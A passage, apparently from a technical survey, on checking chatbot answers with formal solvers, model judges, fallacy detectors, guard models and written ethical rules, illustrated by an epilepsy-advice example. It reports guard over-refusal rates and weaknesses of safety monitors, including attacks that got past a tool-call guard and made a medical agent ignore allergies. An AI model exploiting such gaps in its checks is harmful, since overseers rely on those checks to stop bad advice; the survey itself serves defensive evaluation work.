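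In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertised "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses". In the published test, the strictest setting recognised about 16 of every 100 correct answers, and its overall accuracy was 42.7%. Many customers would take the advertised figure to mean that the product recognises 99 of every 100. The notice gives no source for the figure, which may be the soundness score or the result of a later test with vetted policies.

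The judges ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now several generations old. Bayless and colleagues expect better language models to improve the translations. Such models would presumably improve the judges too, so we can't tell from the old results which approach would do better today.

### What human vetting adds

Real policies are longer and messier than those in the main test. Bayless and colleagues therefore had the refund policy of the airline Ryanair translated twice, once automatically and once with a person revising the rules. They tested both versions on 62 items, 44 correct and 18 faulty. The unrevised version approved 11 correct items and 2 faulty ones, while the revised version approved 20 correct items and no faulty ones.

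That is a real improvement, although the revised version still rejected more than half of the correct items. Approving none of the 18 faulty items is also weak evidence of a very low error rate, because a checker that wrongly approved 10% of such items would still have about a 15% chance of making no mistakes on 18 of them. Only about a third of the tests were held out from the revision, so the revised rules may be partly tailored to the rest.

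The revision took several person-hours, some of them spent on questions that only the airline can answer. The policy offers a possible refund when departure is delayed by at least five hours, but leaves unclear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it. It also covers a death before the day of travel, but leaves unclear whether it covers one on the day itself.

Longer documents would need far more work, since a 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Bayless and colleagues list numerical tables, cross-references, unstated assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and nested negations as hard to translate. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, because three models have to translate the text. AWS says the product handles only US English.

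### Rival systems from 2026

IBM's system answers questions from a policy instead of checking another model's answers, but it divides the work in much the same way. A strong model translates the policy once. For each question, a second model extracts the facts and a solver applies the rules. On airline baggage fees, Nair and colleagues report 94% to 100% accuracy with three larger models and 61% with the smallest. Without the solver, the same models never exceeded 38%.

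On income tax, accuracy was 31% with all four models. Since the score didn't change with the model, the most likely cause is the translated tax code, which was the same for all four. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translated policies have gaps.

The solver gave no advantage on rules about workplace conduct. The system scored 93% to 97%, and the models alone scored 95% or 96%. The rules were simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. Once the model had decided whether a situation fell under a rule, almost no reasoning was left for the solver. With many ethical rules, too, the hard part is deciding whether something counts as harmful or deceptive.

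*PL-Guard* (2026) tries to handle such judgements with probabilities. A language model estimates how likely each relevant fact is to hold, and a logic program combines the estimates under a safety policy. In a test that mixed safe and unsafe requests, unsafe compliance fell from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% under a model judge. But the system wrongly refused 14.4% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the judge. The policy was written by hand, so the result doesn't show how well automatic translation would work.

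Other systems check actions instead of answers. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, December 2026) describes a new Amazon service that blocks an agent's tool calls, the commands through which it acts on other software, if they violate company policy. A tool call usually has a fixed form, such as a refund command with an order number and an amount, so there is less prose to translate.

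*LEANGUARD* (2026), another guard for tool calls, shows that checking these calls can miss harm in the agent's written reply. In one set of tests, the guard let through no call that its formal policy prohibited. But in other tests, attacks whose harm lay in the written reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41.0% without the guard. In medical tests, an attacker could get the agent to ignore a patient's allergies without any tool call.

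### A correct proof of the wrong sentence

The epilepsy draft shows how a solver can approve a bad argument without making a mistake. A careful translation of its first three claims would use separate predicates for what can happen and what will happen:

1. ∀x (Epilepsy(x) → CanHaveSeizure(x))
2. Epilepsy(colleague)
3. WillHaveSeizure(colleague)

The third formula doesn't follow from the first two. But if a less careful translator uses a single predicate, HasSeizure, in both places, the third formula does follow, and the solver proves it correctly.

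The solver receives only the formulas, so it can't detect that the translation dropped "can". A proof shows how the formulas relate to each other but doesn't establish that they mean the same as the original sentences. Comparing three translations helps only if the translators make different mistakes, because the confidence score is still 3/3 if all three drop "can".

A translator can also hide an error by correcting it. Language models tend to produce sensible text, so one might translate "he will have a seizure" as "he could have a seizure". The checker would then approve a claim that the draft didn't make. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests for this in mathematical reasoning by changing correct statements into incorrect ones and checking whether the translations preserve the errors. According to the paper, earlier evaluations typically assumed that the original statements were correct, so they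 didn't test this ability, which is the one a checker needs most.

Mistranslation is common enough to matter. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a system translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check of their meaning. Human reviewers attributed most of the gap to translation errors. Newer models seem to do much better. The same check rejected 54 translations by two later models, but a review found real translation errors in only 4 of them. Everyday advice is less precise than mathematical statements, so it may still be harder to translate correctly.

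Researchers also lack reliable reference formulas for ordinary English. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two standard collections of sentences paired with formulas, and found that about 32% of the formulas in FOLIO and 39% in MALLS misrepresented their sentences. Some sentences had several defensible translations, so a good translation could be marked wrong for differing from the reference. Singh and colleagues compared Logic-LM and LINC on FOLIO. The audit also corrected 17 of FOLIO's answer labels, about 8% of the part it examined, so small differences between scores on FOLIO mean little.

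In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out that many evaluations mix up choosing a vocabulary with translating a sentence into it. The lost "can" is a vocabulary error, because the translator had one predicate but needed two. In Amazon's system, the policy fixes the vocabulary in advance. If the policy has no variable for a possible seizure, even a perfect translator cannot express it.

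One partial remedy is to translate the formulas back into English and then into formulas again. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had models do this for Texas traffic and wildlife laws, and a solver checked whether the two sets of formulas were equivalent. Rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed, so the method does catch errors. But if the first translation drops "can", the English made from it will lack "can" too, and the two formulas may still match.

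Catching that error requires comparing the formula with the original sentence. A language model can do this with little effort, but as *SemantEq* (2026) notes, it gives no checkable proof of its verdict. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for invented premises, mistranslations and omissions in translated logic problems. The researchers checked 50 cases by hand and found 6 in which the model had missed a subtle error, such as one predicate replaced by another.

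### Answers without a policy document

Amazon's check needs a policy to test answers against. Suppose the user's company has uploaded a staff handbook that requires a report only when a colleague's illness endangers others. The check would then label the epilepsy draft's claim that the user must report the colleague "Satisfiable", because the draft leaves open whether anyone is in danger. It would probably return "NoTranslations" for the prediction of a seizure, because a handbook is unlikely to have a variable for it.

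Most people who ask a chatbot for advice, an explanation or an opinion don't have such a document. With no rules in M, the solver can use only the draft's own statements. It can still find contradictions among them, but it would reject nearly every ordinary argument because it leaves some premises unstated.

In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) have a language model supply the missing premises. In one example, a child qualifies for a benefit if under 21 and living with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent. The reasoning step "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth year until the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The solver then checks that the new premise is consistent with what came before and that the step follows.

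The method approved a model's reasoning on 45% of simple logic problems, 25% of biomedical questions and 15% of tax law questions. Between 84% and 94% of the approved cases had the right final answer. On the biomedical questions, 84.3% of approved answers were right, hardly better than the 81.4% for all answers.

The solver can't check whether an added premise is true, so a language model has to do that as well. It accepted between 84% and 93% of the common-sense premises. This may work well enough for facts about age. But the system could also add a disputed moral rule, such as a duty to report anyone who could have a seizure at work, and the solver would then prove the epilepsy draft's last claim. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee that either the premises or the translation is correct.

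Singh and colleagues, several of whom also work for AWS, argue that formally checking every claim doesn't suit the ambiguity of ordinary language. Their system sends claims about mathematics, logic and time to a solver, and common-sense, vague or probabilistic claims to a panel of model judges. Words such as "likely" and "possibly" mark a claim as vague. Advice on how to treat a colleague consists largely of claims of the second kind, so the judges would do most of the checking.

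## Checking logic with a language model as judge

A checker can also assess an argument in ordinary English, without translating it into formulas. The tools range from small classifiers that compare two sentences to general language models that grade a whole answer against written criteria. They can't prove anything, but they can process the hedged and vague sentences that make up most advice.

### Cogency as the standard

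In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) survey theories of argument going back to Aristotle. They note that most arguments in natural language are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion even if the premises stay true. They therefore assess such arguments for cogency rather than validity.

A cogent argument needs premises that are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. The premises of the epilepsy draft are acceptable, because the user supplied the diagnosis and people with epilepsy can have seizures at work. They are also relevant, but they aren't sufficient, because they show only that a seizure is possible.

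The scheme's 15 dimensions include cogency and effectiveness, which is how well an argument persuades its audience. A logic checker should ignore effectiveness, since a bad argument does more harm when it is persuasive, but even experts seem to find it hard to separate from cogency. When three experts rated 304 short texts from debate websites, their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.81. A checker should also be careful about demanding that an answer deal with every foreseeable objection. Only one of the 304 texts got the top score for that, and 231 got the lowest.

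The experts often disagreed about cogency. All three gave the same score, on a three-point scale, to 40% of the texts. If they had assigned scores at random in the same overall proportions, all three would have agreed on about 20%. At least two of the three agreed on 92% of the texts, but random scoring would have produced about 90%.

### Entailment classifiers and step verifiers

An entailment classifier takes two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (usually labelled "entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). If the premise is the first two claims in the epilepsy draft and the hypothesis is "The user's colleague will have a seizure at work", the right label is "neutral".

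Such classifiers are small and fast, but they can learn shortcuts. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) cite two early examples in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*. In 2018, researchers recovered labels in standard data from the hypothesis alone. In 2019, others found classifiers relying on superficial patterns of sentence structure. A classifier that relied on shared words might well approve the prediction in the epilepsy draft, because nearly all of its words also appear in the premises.

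A developer learns little from even a correct "neutral", because the label covers both an argument that is missing only the premise that a frog is an animal and an argument with no support at all. A checker that rejected every "neutral" would have the same problem with unstated premises as a solver.

A step verifier takes a question and a chain of reasoning and scores each step. Developers have built step verifiers mainly for mathematics, where they can train them on people's judgements of individual steps or on how often a step leads to the correct final answer. The second method can reward a bad step that happens to lead to the correct answer. It also needs an answer key, which doesn't exist for a question about how to treat a colleague.

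A verifier that checks each step separately can miss how uncertainty accumulates across steps. Suppose an answer relies on a chain of five possible events, beginning with the colleague having a seizure, falling, and hitting a machine, and each event is 90% likely given the ones before it. A verifier that approves any step above 80% would approve all five, but the chance that they all happen is only about 59%. A verifier can also miss what the answer leaves out. If the draft never mentions the colleague's privacy, the verifier has no step about privacy to score.

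### Fallacy detectors

A fallacy detector takes a passage and returns the name of a reasoning error, such as "slippery slope" or "appeal to authority", or else "none". Detection is difficult because most fallacies resemble good arguments. Citing a climatologist about the climate is reasonable, while citing a talk-show host about it is a fallacious appeal to authority. Both arguments have the same pattern, which the philosopher Douglas Walton called an argumentation scheme. They differ in the answer to a critical question, in this case whether the person cited is an expert on the subject.

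The collections that researchers use to test fallacy detectors contain very few good arguments that use a fallacy's pattern correctly. Two annotators examined 183 items that four collections had labelled as free of fallacies, and found only three such arguments. They agreed on 86% of the items, but much less often on which ones belonged to this group.

Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model write sound arguments that matched the patterns of eight fallacies. Three people who hadn't seen the detectors' verdicts judged 67 of a sample of 72 to be sound. The table shows how often four detectors called an argument fallacious when it was meant to be sound. The first was a small classifier trained on news comments, and the others were general models answering without step-by-step reasoning.

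| Detector | Ordinary comments flagged | Sound arguments with a fallacy's pattern flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (ModernBERT) | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

In a further test of the trained classifier, the researchers generated a careful argument on the same topic as each original fallacy, but using the pattern of a different fallacy. The classifier labelled 85.9% of these arguments as the fallacy whose pattern they used, and 0.4% as the original fallacy. So it recognised the pattern well but couldn't tell whether the argument used it properly.

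Machine-written arguments may not represent the arguments a checker sees in practice. In comments written by people, the classifier flagged 7 of 13 sound arguments that had a fallacy's pattern, compared with 21 of 110 other arguments. This is consistent with the result for machine-written arguments, but 13 is a small sample. The wording of the question also matters a lot. When Singh and colleagues asked the three general models only whether an argument was fallacious, without asking for the type of fallacy, all three flagged the pattern-matched arguments less often than the ordinary comments.

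These false alarms would be a nuisance in a checker for advice, because good advice often cites experts. The checker might reject a draft that said "His neurologist has cleared him to work, so he can probably do the job safely" as an appeal to authority.

Detectors also miss real fallacies. When the trained classifier got a fallacious comment wrong, it answered "none" about 77% of the time. Errors without a familiar name are probably even easier to miss, such as the change from "can" to "will" in the epilepsy draft, which doesn't clearly fit any of the eight types. Detectors may also mislabel the faults they find. *ArgBench* (2026) gives examples in which two older open models mistook an appeal to emotion for a false dilemma and for a fallacy of relevance. A generator told to fix a false dilemma would then add options and leave the emotional appeal in place.

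### A judge with written criteria

A general model can look for faults that aren't on any list if its instructions explain what to look for. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) recommends teaching models theories of argument instead of only training them on scored examples. It treats freedom from fallacies as a minimal standard that a poor argument can still meet.

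Poole and Jahanbakhsh wrote instructions of this kind for their study of advice tailored to people's values. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument. In Toulmin's terms, the epilepsy draft makes a claim (report him) on grounds (he has epilepsy), and the missing premise connecting them is the warrant. The draft also drops a qualifier by changing "can" to "will", and it offers no rebuttal to the obvious objection about privacy.

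The judge receives the user's situation and the answer, which it treats as a recommendation and a reason. It then scores the "logical quality" of the answer from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A high score requires that:

- the recommendation follows from the situation and the stated reason;
- the reason uses facts the user gave, without inventing any;
- the answer recognises the main trade-off or constraint;
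- the user could actually carry out the recommendation;
- the recommendation and the reason don't contradict each other.

To keep the judge's own preferences out of the score, the instructions also forbid rewarding an answer "just because it is kind, cautious, prosocial, conventional, or morally preferred", or penalising one for being uncomfortable or unconventional. Before scoring, the judge must check whether it would give the same score if the reasoning supported a different moral position.

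The judge returns its verdict as a form with fixed fields. For the epilepsy draft, a good judge would fill it in roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 2 |
| Main recommendation | Report the colleague to the manager. |
| Main reason | He has epilepsy and will have a seizure at work. |
| Unsupported claims | He will have a seizure at work; the user must report him. |
| Ignored trade-offs or constraints | His privacy; whether a seizure would endanger anyone. |
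| Contradictions | None |
| Explanation | The facts show that a seizure is possible, which doesn't establish that one will happen or that the user has a duty to report him. |

A score of 1 would also be defensible, since under the criteria it applies when a recommendation has no support or ignores the central constraint. The list of unsupported claims is more useful than the score because it identifies what the generator needs to fix.

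The entry about trade-offs requires moral judgement as well as logic. To flag that the draft ignores privacy, the judge has to treat privacy as important here. A judge that gives privacy little weight could follow the instructions faithfully and leave the entry blank. A developer who wants separate verdicts on logic and ethics should probably move this entry to the ethical check.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared the judge with 52 people who used the same criteria. The people gave an average score of 4.01 and the judge gave 3.75. The people agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between the judge and the people was somewhat higher but still low, at 0.21.

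The instructions may not have removed the judge's preferences. Advice tailored to values such as achievement, pleasure or wealth scored 3.68 on average, compared with 3.86 for values such as tolerance, humility or tradition. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge was partly penalising the values themselves. That is plausible, but the advice came from a small model, which may produce weaker arguments for goals that its training discourages. Researchers need arguments of known quality to separate these explanations.

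### The content effect

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion built from words such as "all", "some" and "no". Traditional logic has 64 possible pairs of premises, and 27 of them yield a valid conclusion. The researchers filled in each pair with ten sets of related words, such as labradors, dogs and canines, once with a plausible conclusion (one that is true in the real world) and once with an implausible one. That made 64 × 10 × 2 = 1,280 syllogisms.

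An argument's validity can conflict with the plausibility of its conclusion. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, although its conclusion is absurd. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. People tend to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, a mistake psychologists call a content effect.

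To measure it in models, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared accuracy (A) between plausible and implausible conclusions, separately for valid and invalid arguments:

Δ(valid) = A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)

Δ(invalid) = A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)

content effect = ½ × (Δ(valid) + Δ(invalid))

A score of 0 means plausibility makes no overall difference, and 1 means the model judges by plausibility alone. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts from two open Alibaba models, which either answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

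| | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| **Content effect** | **0.348** | **0.096** | **0.213** | **0.014** |

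When Qwen2.5-32B answers immediately, the two differences are 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, which average to the content effect of 0.348. The content effect for Qwen3-14B is listed as 0.014, but the accuracies above it give 0.018, and the paper's appendix has 0.017. All three values are close to zero.

If Qwen2.5-32B were the checker and answered without reasoning step by step, it would approve 32.5% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, but only 2% of those with implausible ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduces these rates to about 13% and zero. Developers train chatbots to be accurate and agreeable, so most chatbot drafts will have plausible conclusions. A checker would therefore mostly review the kind of argument whose flaws it is more likely to miss.

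A second version of the epilepsy draft makes the same prediction that the colleague will have a seizure at work, but ends with "so you should ask him privately how you can help." The advice is much better, but the reasoning still turns "can" into "will". A biased judge could easily catch the error in the first version and miss it in the second. The user would then get kind advice along with a false belief about a colleague's health. If a developer trained the generator on such verdicts, it would learn to reach agreeable conclusions instead of arguing better.

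The bias also causes false rejections. When answering immediately, Qwen2.5-32B rejected 39% of valid arguments with implausible conclusions and none of those with plausible ones. A checker with this bias could block a well-argued answer because its conclusion is surprising.

### Reducing the bias

Step-by-step reasoning reduced content effects in most of the ten models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested. The effects ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 when the models answered at once, and from −0.006 to 0.147 when they reasoned first. The exception was Qwen3-32B, whose effect was already small and didn't fall.

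*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) is less encouraging, reporting that step-by-step reasoning often shows the same bias as a direct answer. The model constructs an argument for whichever verdict seems plausible. However, the models were told to finish within a few sentences, which may have left too little room to work out the logic. A developer who shortens the judge's reasoning to save time may lose some of its benefit.

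Another approach is to change the model's internal activity. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the models represented "valid" and "true" in similar ways, so that strengthening the signal for one could change the verdict on the other. They suspect models learn this from ordinary text, where valid arguments usually have true premises. An adjustment that separated the two signals cut the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.348 to 0.072, but raised its accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on plausibility. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

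A developer without that access can hide the content from the judge. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a research competition that used 960 syllogisms and lowered a system's score if plausibility influenced its verdicts. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) presents an entry that reduced each syllogism to its logical form and let a fixed program decide whether it was valid. In English, this completely removed plausibility's influence on the validity verdicts.

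A judge could use the same method on the epilepsy draft by replacing its terms with letters: "People with E can have S. He has E. So he will have S." The missing "can" in the conclusion is now hard to overlook, because the details about the colleague and the advice are gone. But this works only for faults of form. The strength of the argument "The last forty Xs were late, so the next X will probably be late" depends on what X is, so a judge of cogency has to see the content.

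### Newer models

The strongest models now make few mistakes on syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, scored at least 99%. Their accuracy differed by less than two percentage points between syllogisms where logic and belief agreed and those where the two conflicted.

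Across all 14 models the average difference was 10.8 points, but that figure is probably a poor measure of belief's influence. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable, so most cases where logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, and most cases where they "conflicted" were valid. A model that answered "invalid" every time would show a difference of about 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest difference, 46.9 points, and it recognised only 16% of the valid arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by comparing valid arguments only with other valid ones and invalid arguments only with other invalid ones.

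The near-perfect scores are more informative, since a model that is almost always right can't be making many errors from bias of any kind. They suggest that the content effect is a minor concern for a developer using a strong model on arguments this simple. A small model, which a developer might choose to keep the check fast and cheap, needs testing first.

### From three lines to a paragraph

Poddar and colleagues warn that results on syllogisms may not carry over to more complex reasoning. One difference is that a syllogism states its two premises and its conclusion, while a judge reading a paragraph has to find the argument first. The judge may fill a gap with a sensible premise as if the text had stated it, and it is more likely to do so when it would rate the conclusion true without any argument. That would make the bias worse in prose than in syllogisms.

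A conclusion's plausibility is also legitimate evidence in everyday reasoning. If a careful argument concludes that dogs are cats, a sensible reader suspects one of the premises. A judge of cogency must use its knowledge of the world to decide whether the premises are acceptable, but must not let a believable conclusion make up for weak support. This is harder than ignoring the content, as a logic puzzle requires.

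The results on fallacies suggest that high scores on puzzles don't guarantee good judgement of prose. Claude Sonnet 5 is newer than any of the models in the syllogism tests, yet it flagged more than a third of the sound arguments that resembled fallacies. It was not using step-by-step reasoning, and a judge that reasons step by step might do better.

A developer can test directly for the content effect by giving the judge pairs of drafts that contain the same error, with one draft ending in more welcome advice than the other. The two versions of the epilepsy draft are such a pair. Their overall scores may reasonably differ, because asking the colleague in private meets a constraint that reporting him does not. But the judge should list the prediction that he will have a seizure as an unsupported claim both times.

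## Checking an answer against written ethical rules

Logically sound advice can still be harmful, so the checker also has to test whether the advice is acceptable. The most common method is to write rules in advance and compare each draft with them.

### From a value to a rule

Most people accept the value "respect people's privacy", but a checker can't apply it consistently, because it leaves open what counts as private and when something else matters more. To make it usable, a developer has to state what content it prohibits, define the terms, give examples of prohibited and allowed answers, and list the exceptions. A rule for the epilepsy case might look like this:

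| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Value | People should be able to decide who knows about their health. |
| Prohibited content | Advice to reveal a real, identifiable person's health condition, without that person's agreement, to someone who doesn't know about it. |
| Definitions | "Health condition" covers diagnoses, symptoms, treatments and suspected illnesses. "Advice" covers recommendations, instructions and messages written for the user to send. |
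| Examples | Prohibited: "Tell your manager that he has epilepsy." Allowed: "Ask him what he would like people to do if he has a seizure." |
| Emergency exception | In a medical emergency, an answer may advise telling whoever is giving help. |
| Danger exception | If the conversation gives a specific reason to expect serious harm, an answer may advise telling someone who can prevent it. It must suggest speaking to the person first, and reveal no more than the danger requires. |

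The epilepsy draft breaks this rule whether "report him" refers to the epilepsy or to a future seizure, because a seizure is a symptom. Neither exception applies, since nobody needs medical help and the user hasn't mentioned any specific danger.

Now suppose the user had added that the colleague drives a forklift truck and blacked out at the wheel last week. The generator might then write:

> Ask him today to stop driving and to tell the manager himself. If he refuses, tell the manager that he isn't safe to drive at the moment. You don't need to mention epilepsy.

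This still reveals something about the man's health, because the manager will probably guess that the reason is medical. But the blackout is a specific reason to expect serious harm, the user speaks to the colleague first, and the manager learns only what is needed to prevent that harm. The answer therefore passes under the danger exception. A checker shown only the draft would reject it, because the blackout appears only in the user's message.

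A different answer exposes a gap in the rule:

> Tell your manager that someone on the team could have a seizure at work, and ask for first-aid training for everyone. Don't say who it is.

The answer leaves out the colleague's name, so a checker might classify the colleague as not identifiable. But in a team of three, the manager could probably work out who it is. The developer could change "identifiable" to "identifiable by the person who is told", and decide what the checker should do when the team's size is unknown. The user would lose little if the checker rejected this draft, because the generator could instead suggest asking for first-aid training without mentioning seizures.

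### Guard models with fixed categories

Developers train a guard model to sort text into allowed and disallowed categories. They choose the categories before training, and the model learns to recognise them from labelled examples.

One of the most thoroughly documented safety classifiers is Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team describes in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team trained it on 1.19 million examples, about 59% of them answers and the rest questions. Given a conversation, it classifies either the latest question or the latest answer. It returns a safety label, the category of any harm and, for answers, whether the text is a refusal.

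The categories for answers are violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, political misinformation and copyright violation. The personal information category includes unauthorised disclosure of medical records, which comes close to the epilepsy case, but the draft only advises the user to pass on what they already know and contains no medical record. The "unethical acts" category covers any immoral content, so it might include the draft, but this definition is too broad to give the model much guidance.

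Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. To create the middle label, the team trained some models to be lenient and others to be severe, and marked examples as controversial when the two groups labeled them differently. A developer can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

Other guards give the developer finer control. *PGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, describes a guard that reads the generator's internal activity as it writes. After each token (a word or part of a word), the guard gives every risk category a probability between 0 and 1, and flags the text if any probability reaches that category's threshold. If the epilepsy draft scored 0.6 for privacy, a threshold of 0.5 would stop it and a threshold of 0.7 would release it. The developer can set separate thresholds for questions and answers,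 to tolerate an alarming question but still be strict about the reply.

PGuard added at most 2.26% to the total response time of a large model, far less than running a second model would. But it needs access to the generator's internals, and it depends on the generator's representation of the text, so it is less independent than an outside checker.

### Scores on questions and on answers

The Qwen team compared several guards on seven English tests of questions and seven of answers. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, labels text as safe or unsafe and lists the categories violated, according to NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b*. WildGuard and PolyGuard come from other research groups. The scores are F1, so they reflect both missed harm and false alarms.

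Two of the question tests, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful requests. A guard that flagged everything would score 100 on them, so the middle column leaves them out. That column and the bottom two rows are calculated from the team's published scores.

| Guard | Questions, all seven tests | Questions, five mixed tests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 75.9 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
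| WildGuard | 85.8 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard | 87.0 | 82.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode for each test | 90.0 | 86.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, always strict | 86.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, always loose | 86.3 | 81.6 | 82.4 |

Qwen3Guard's headline scores, 90.0 and 83.9, come from whichever mode did better on each test. With the mode fixed in advance, it scores slightly below PolyGuard on questions but still has the best score on answers, which matters more for a check before release.

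Answers look harder to classify than questions when scores are averaged over all seven tests. *ConsisGuard* (2026) gives a plausible reason, that harm in an answer can be hidden in procedural details or surrounded by harmless text. But for most of these guards, the difference shrinks or disappears when the two tests that contain only harmful requests are excluded, so the evidence that answers are harder is weaker than the usual averages suggest.

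The scores also depend on how well a guard's rules match those of the people who labelled the test. On the Aegis question set, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, whose labellers were more permissive, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Switching modes changed the score more than switching between most of the guards in the table. A developer should therefore test a guard on answers labelled under the company's own rules.

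### Judges that read the policy

A developer has to retrain a guard with fixed categories to add the epilepsy rule. The developer can instead use a model judge that receives the policy together with the draft.

OpenAI tested its open judge, gpt-oss-safeguard, by giving it several policies at once. A case counted as correct only if the model classified the text correctly under every policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main reasoning model, got 43.2%, and a judge OpenAI uses internally got 52.2%.

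The larger version had an F1 of 79.3 on ToxicChat, between the scores of Qwen3Guard-8B's two modes. OpenAI gives no separate score for answers, so these results don't show which model would be better at checking drafts.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, set a similar task, with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies. The judge had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke. The best of the 15 models tested was GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken:

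| Policy | Cases with exactly the right set of broken rules |
|---|---|
| Separate rules | 54.0% |
| Rules with exceptions and extra conditions | 35.3% |
| The same structure, rewritten with invented concepts | 12.9% |

This is a strict standard. The policies average about 20 rules each, and a judge that was right about each rule 97% of the time would get all 20 right in only about 54% of cases, if its mistakes were independent. A developer who only needs to know whether to release a draft can tolerate some errors about which rule the draft broke.

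The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is more worrying for the epilepsy rule, which depends heavily on its exceptions. In one test conversation, a chatbot helps a user who is under pressure from an editor and has a deadline to compile information about a named person from social media. An exception waives one of the ordinary rules in that situation but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop until lawyers approve the work, which the chatbot didn't do. A judge that applied the exception without its requirement would have approved the conversation. Similarly, a judge could approve advice to go straight to the manager because of the forklift driver's blackout, although the rule requires speaking to the driver first.

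The invented concepts also make the policies harder to read, which may explain part of the drop to 12.9%. But the drop fits a finding in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) that models sometimes fall back on general ideas of what is unsafe instead of applying the criterion they were given. Some models flagged inoffensive descriptions of events, a mistake that could stop an advertiser from placing an ad next to harmless content.

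The judge's written reasoning doesn't fully protect against this. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented material, including wording that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A developer should at least check that any rule quoted in the reasoning appears in the policy.

OpenAI recommends a judge of this kind when the subject is nuanced, labelled examples are scarce and speed matters less than a well-explained verdict. The epilepsy rule fits that description because few companies have thousands of labelled answers about colleagues' illnesses. Judges are slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to select which texts its internal judge should examine. It also sometimes runs the judge in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, but the user may then read a bad answer before the verdict arrives.

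### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, is an unusually well-documented example of a system that checks its answers against rules. It answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services using the guidance on the government's website. It became available to all users of the GOV.UK app in 2026.

The Government Digital Service added the check to its chatbot after red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to the decision record *Output guardrails* (2024), the tests exposed several problems that the team didn't believe it could solve by rewriting the chatbot's instructions.

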